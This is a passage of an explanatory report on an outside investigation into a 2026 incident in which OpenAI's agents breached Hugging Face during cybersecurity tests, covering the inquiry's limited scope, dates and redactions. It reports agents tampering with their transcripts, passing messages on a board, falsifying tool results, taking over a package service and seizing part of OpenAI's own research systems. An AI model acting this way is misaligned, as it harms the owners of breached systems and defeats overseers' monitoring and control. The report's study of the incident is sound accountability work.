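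The results also depend on the definition given to the model. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%.

To estimate *s*, auditors could plant known examples, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for testing human reviewers, or have people read a random sample of sections without seeing the model's conclusions. Both take time, and the investigators had six days. They believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in six days.

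### Who set the limits

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

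The dates were narrow as well. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Formally it began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI's own report covers a longer period and reveals how much lay outside those dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages, and an internal team notices some of this |
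| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents are using a message board; they decide that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the package service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | Agents gain control of part of OpenAI's own research systems |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The investigators could explain why agents joined the attack on 11 July, but not why OpenAI had restarted the tests four days earlier. Preventing another such incident requires knowing both. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

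Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the inquiry covered "only a small part" of what had happened. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that company secrets justify such limits. Outside experts can examine nuclear systems and aircraft, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

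OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, although the investigators' private version had over a hundred. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers can't check this. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about what to write. They stand by their findings, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to weigh that concern.

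The investigators nevertheless consider the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had no obligation to invite them, and it gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted. Cotra told The New York Times that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days.

The evidence grew during the investigation, which is a strong argument for such investigations and for giving them more time. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. A report based on that visit alone would have relied on transcripts covering less than a third of the messages about the attack, and would not have mentioned the falsified tool results, which the team discovered on the last visit. OpenAI assembled the larger set of transcripts after the investigators tried to trace fifteen messages about the attack and found the writers of only three.
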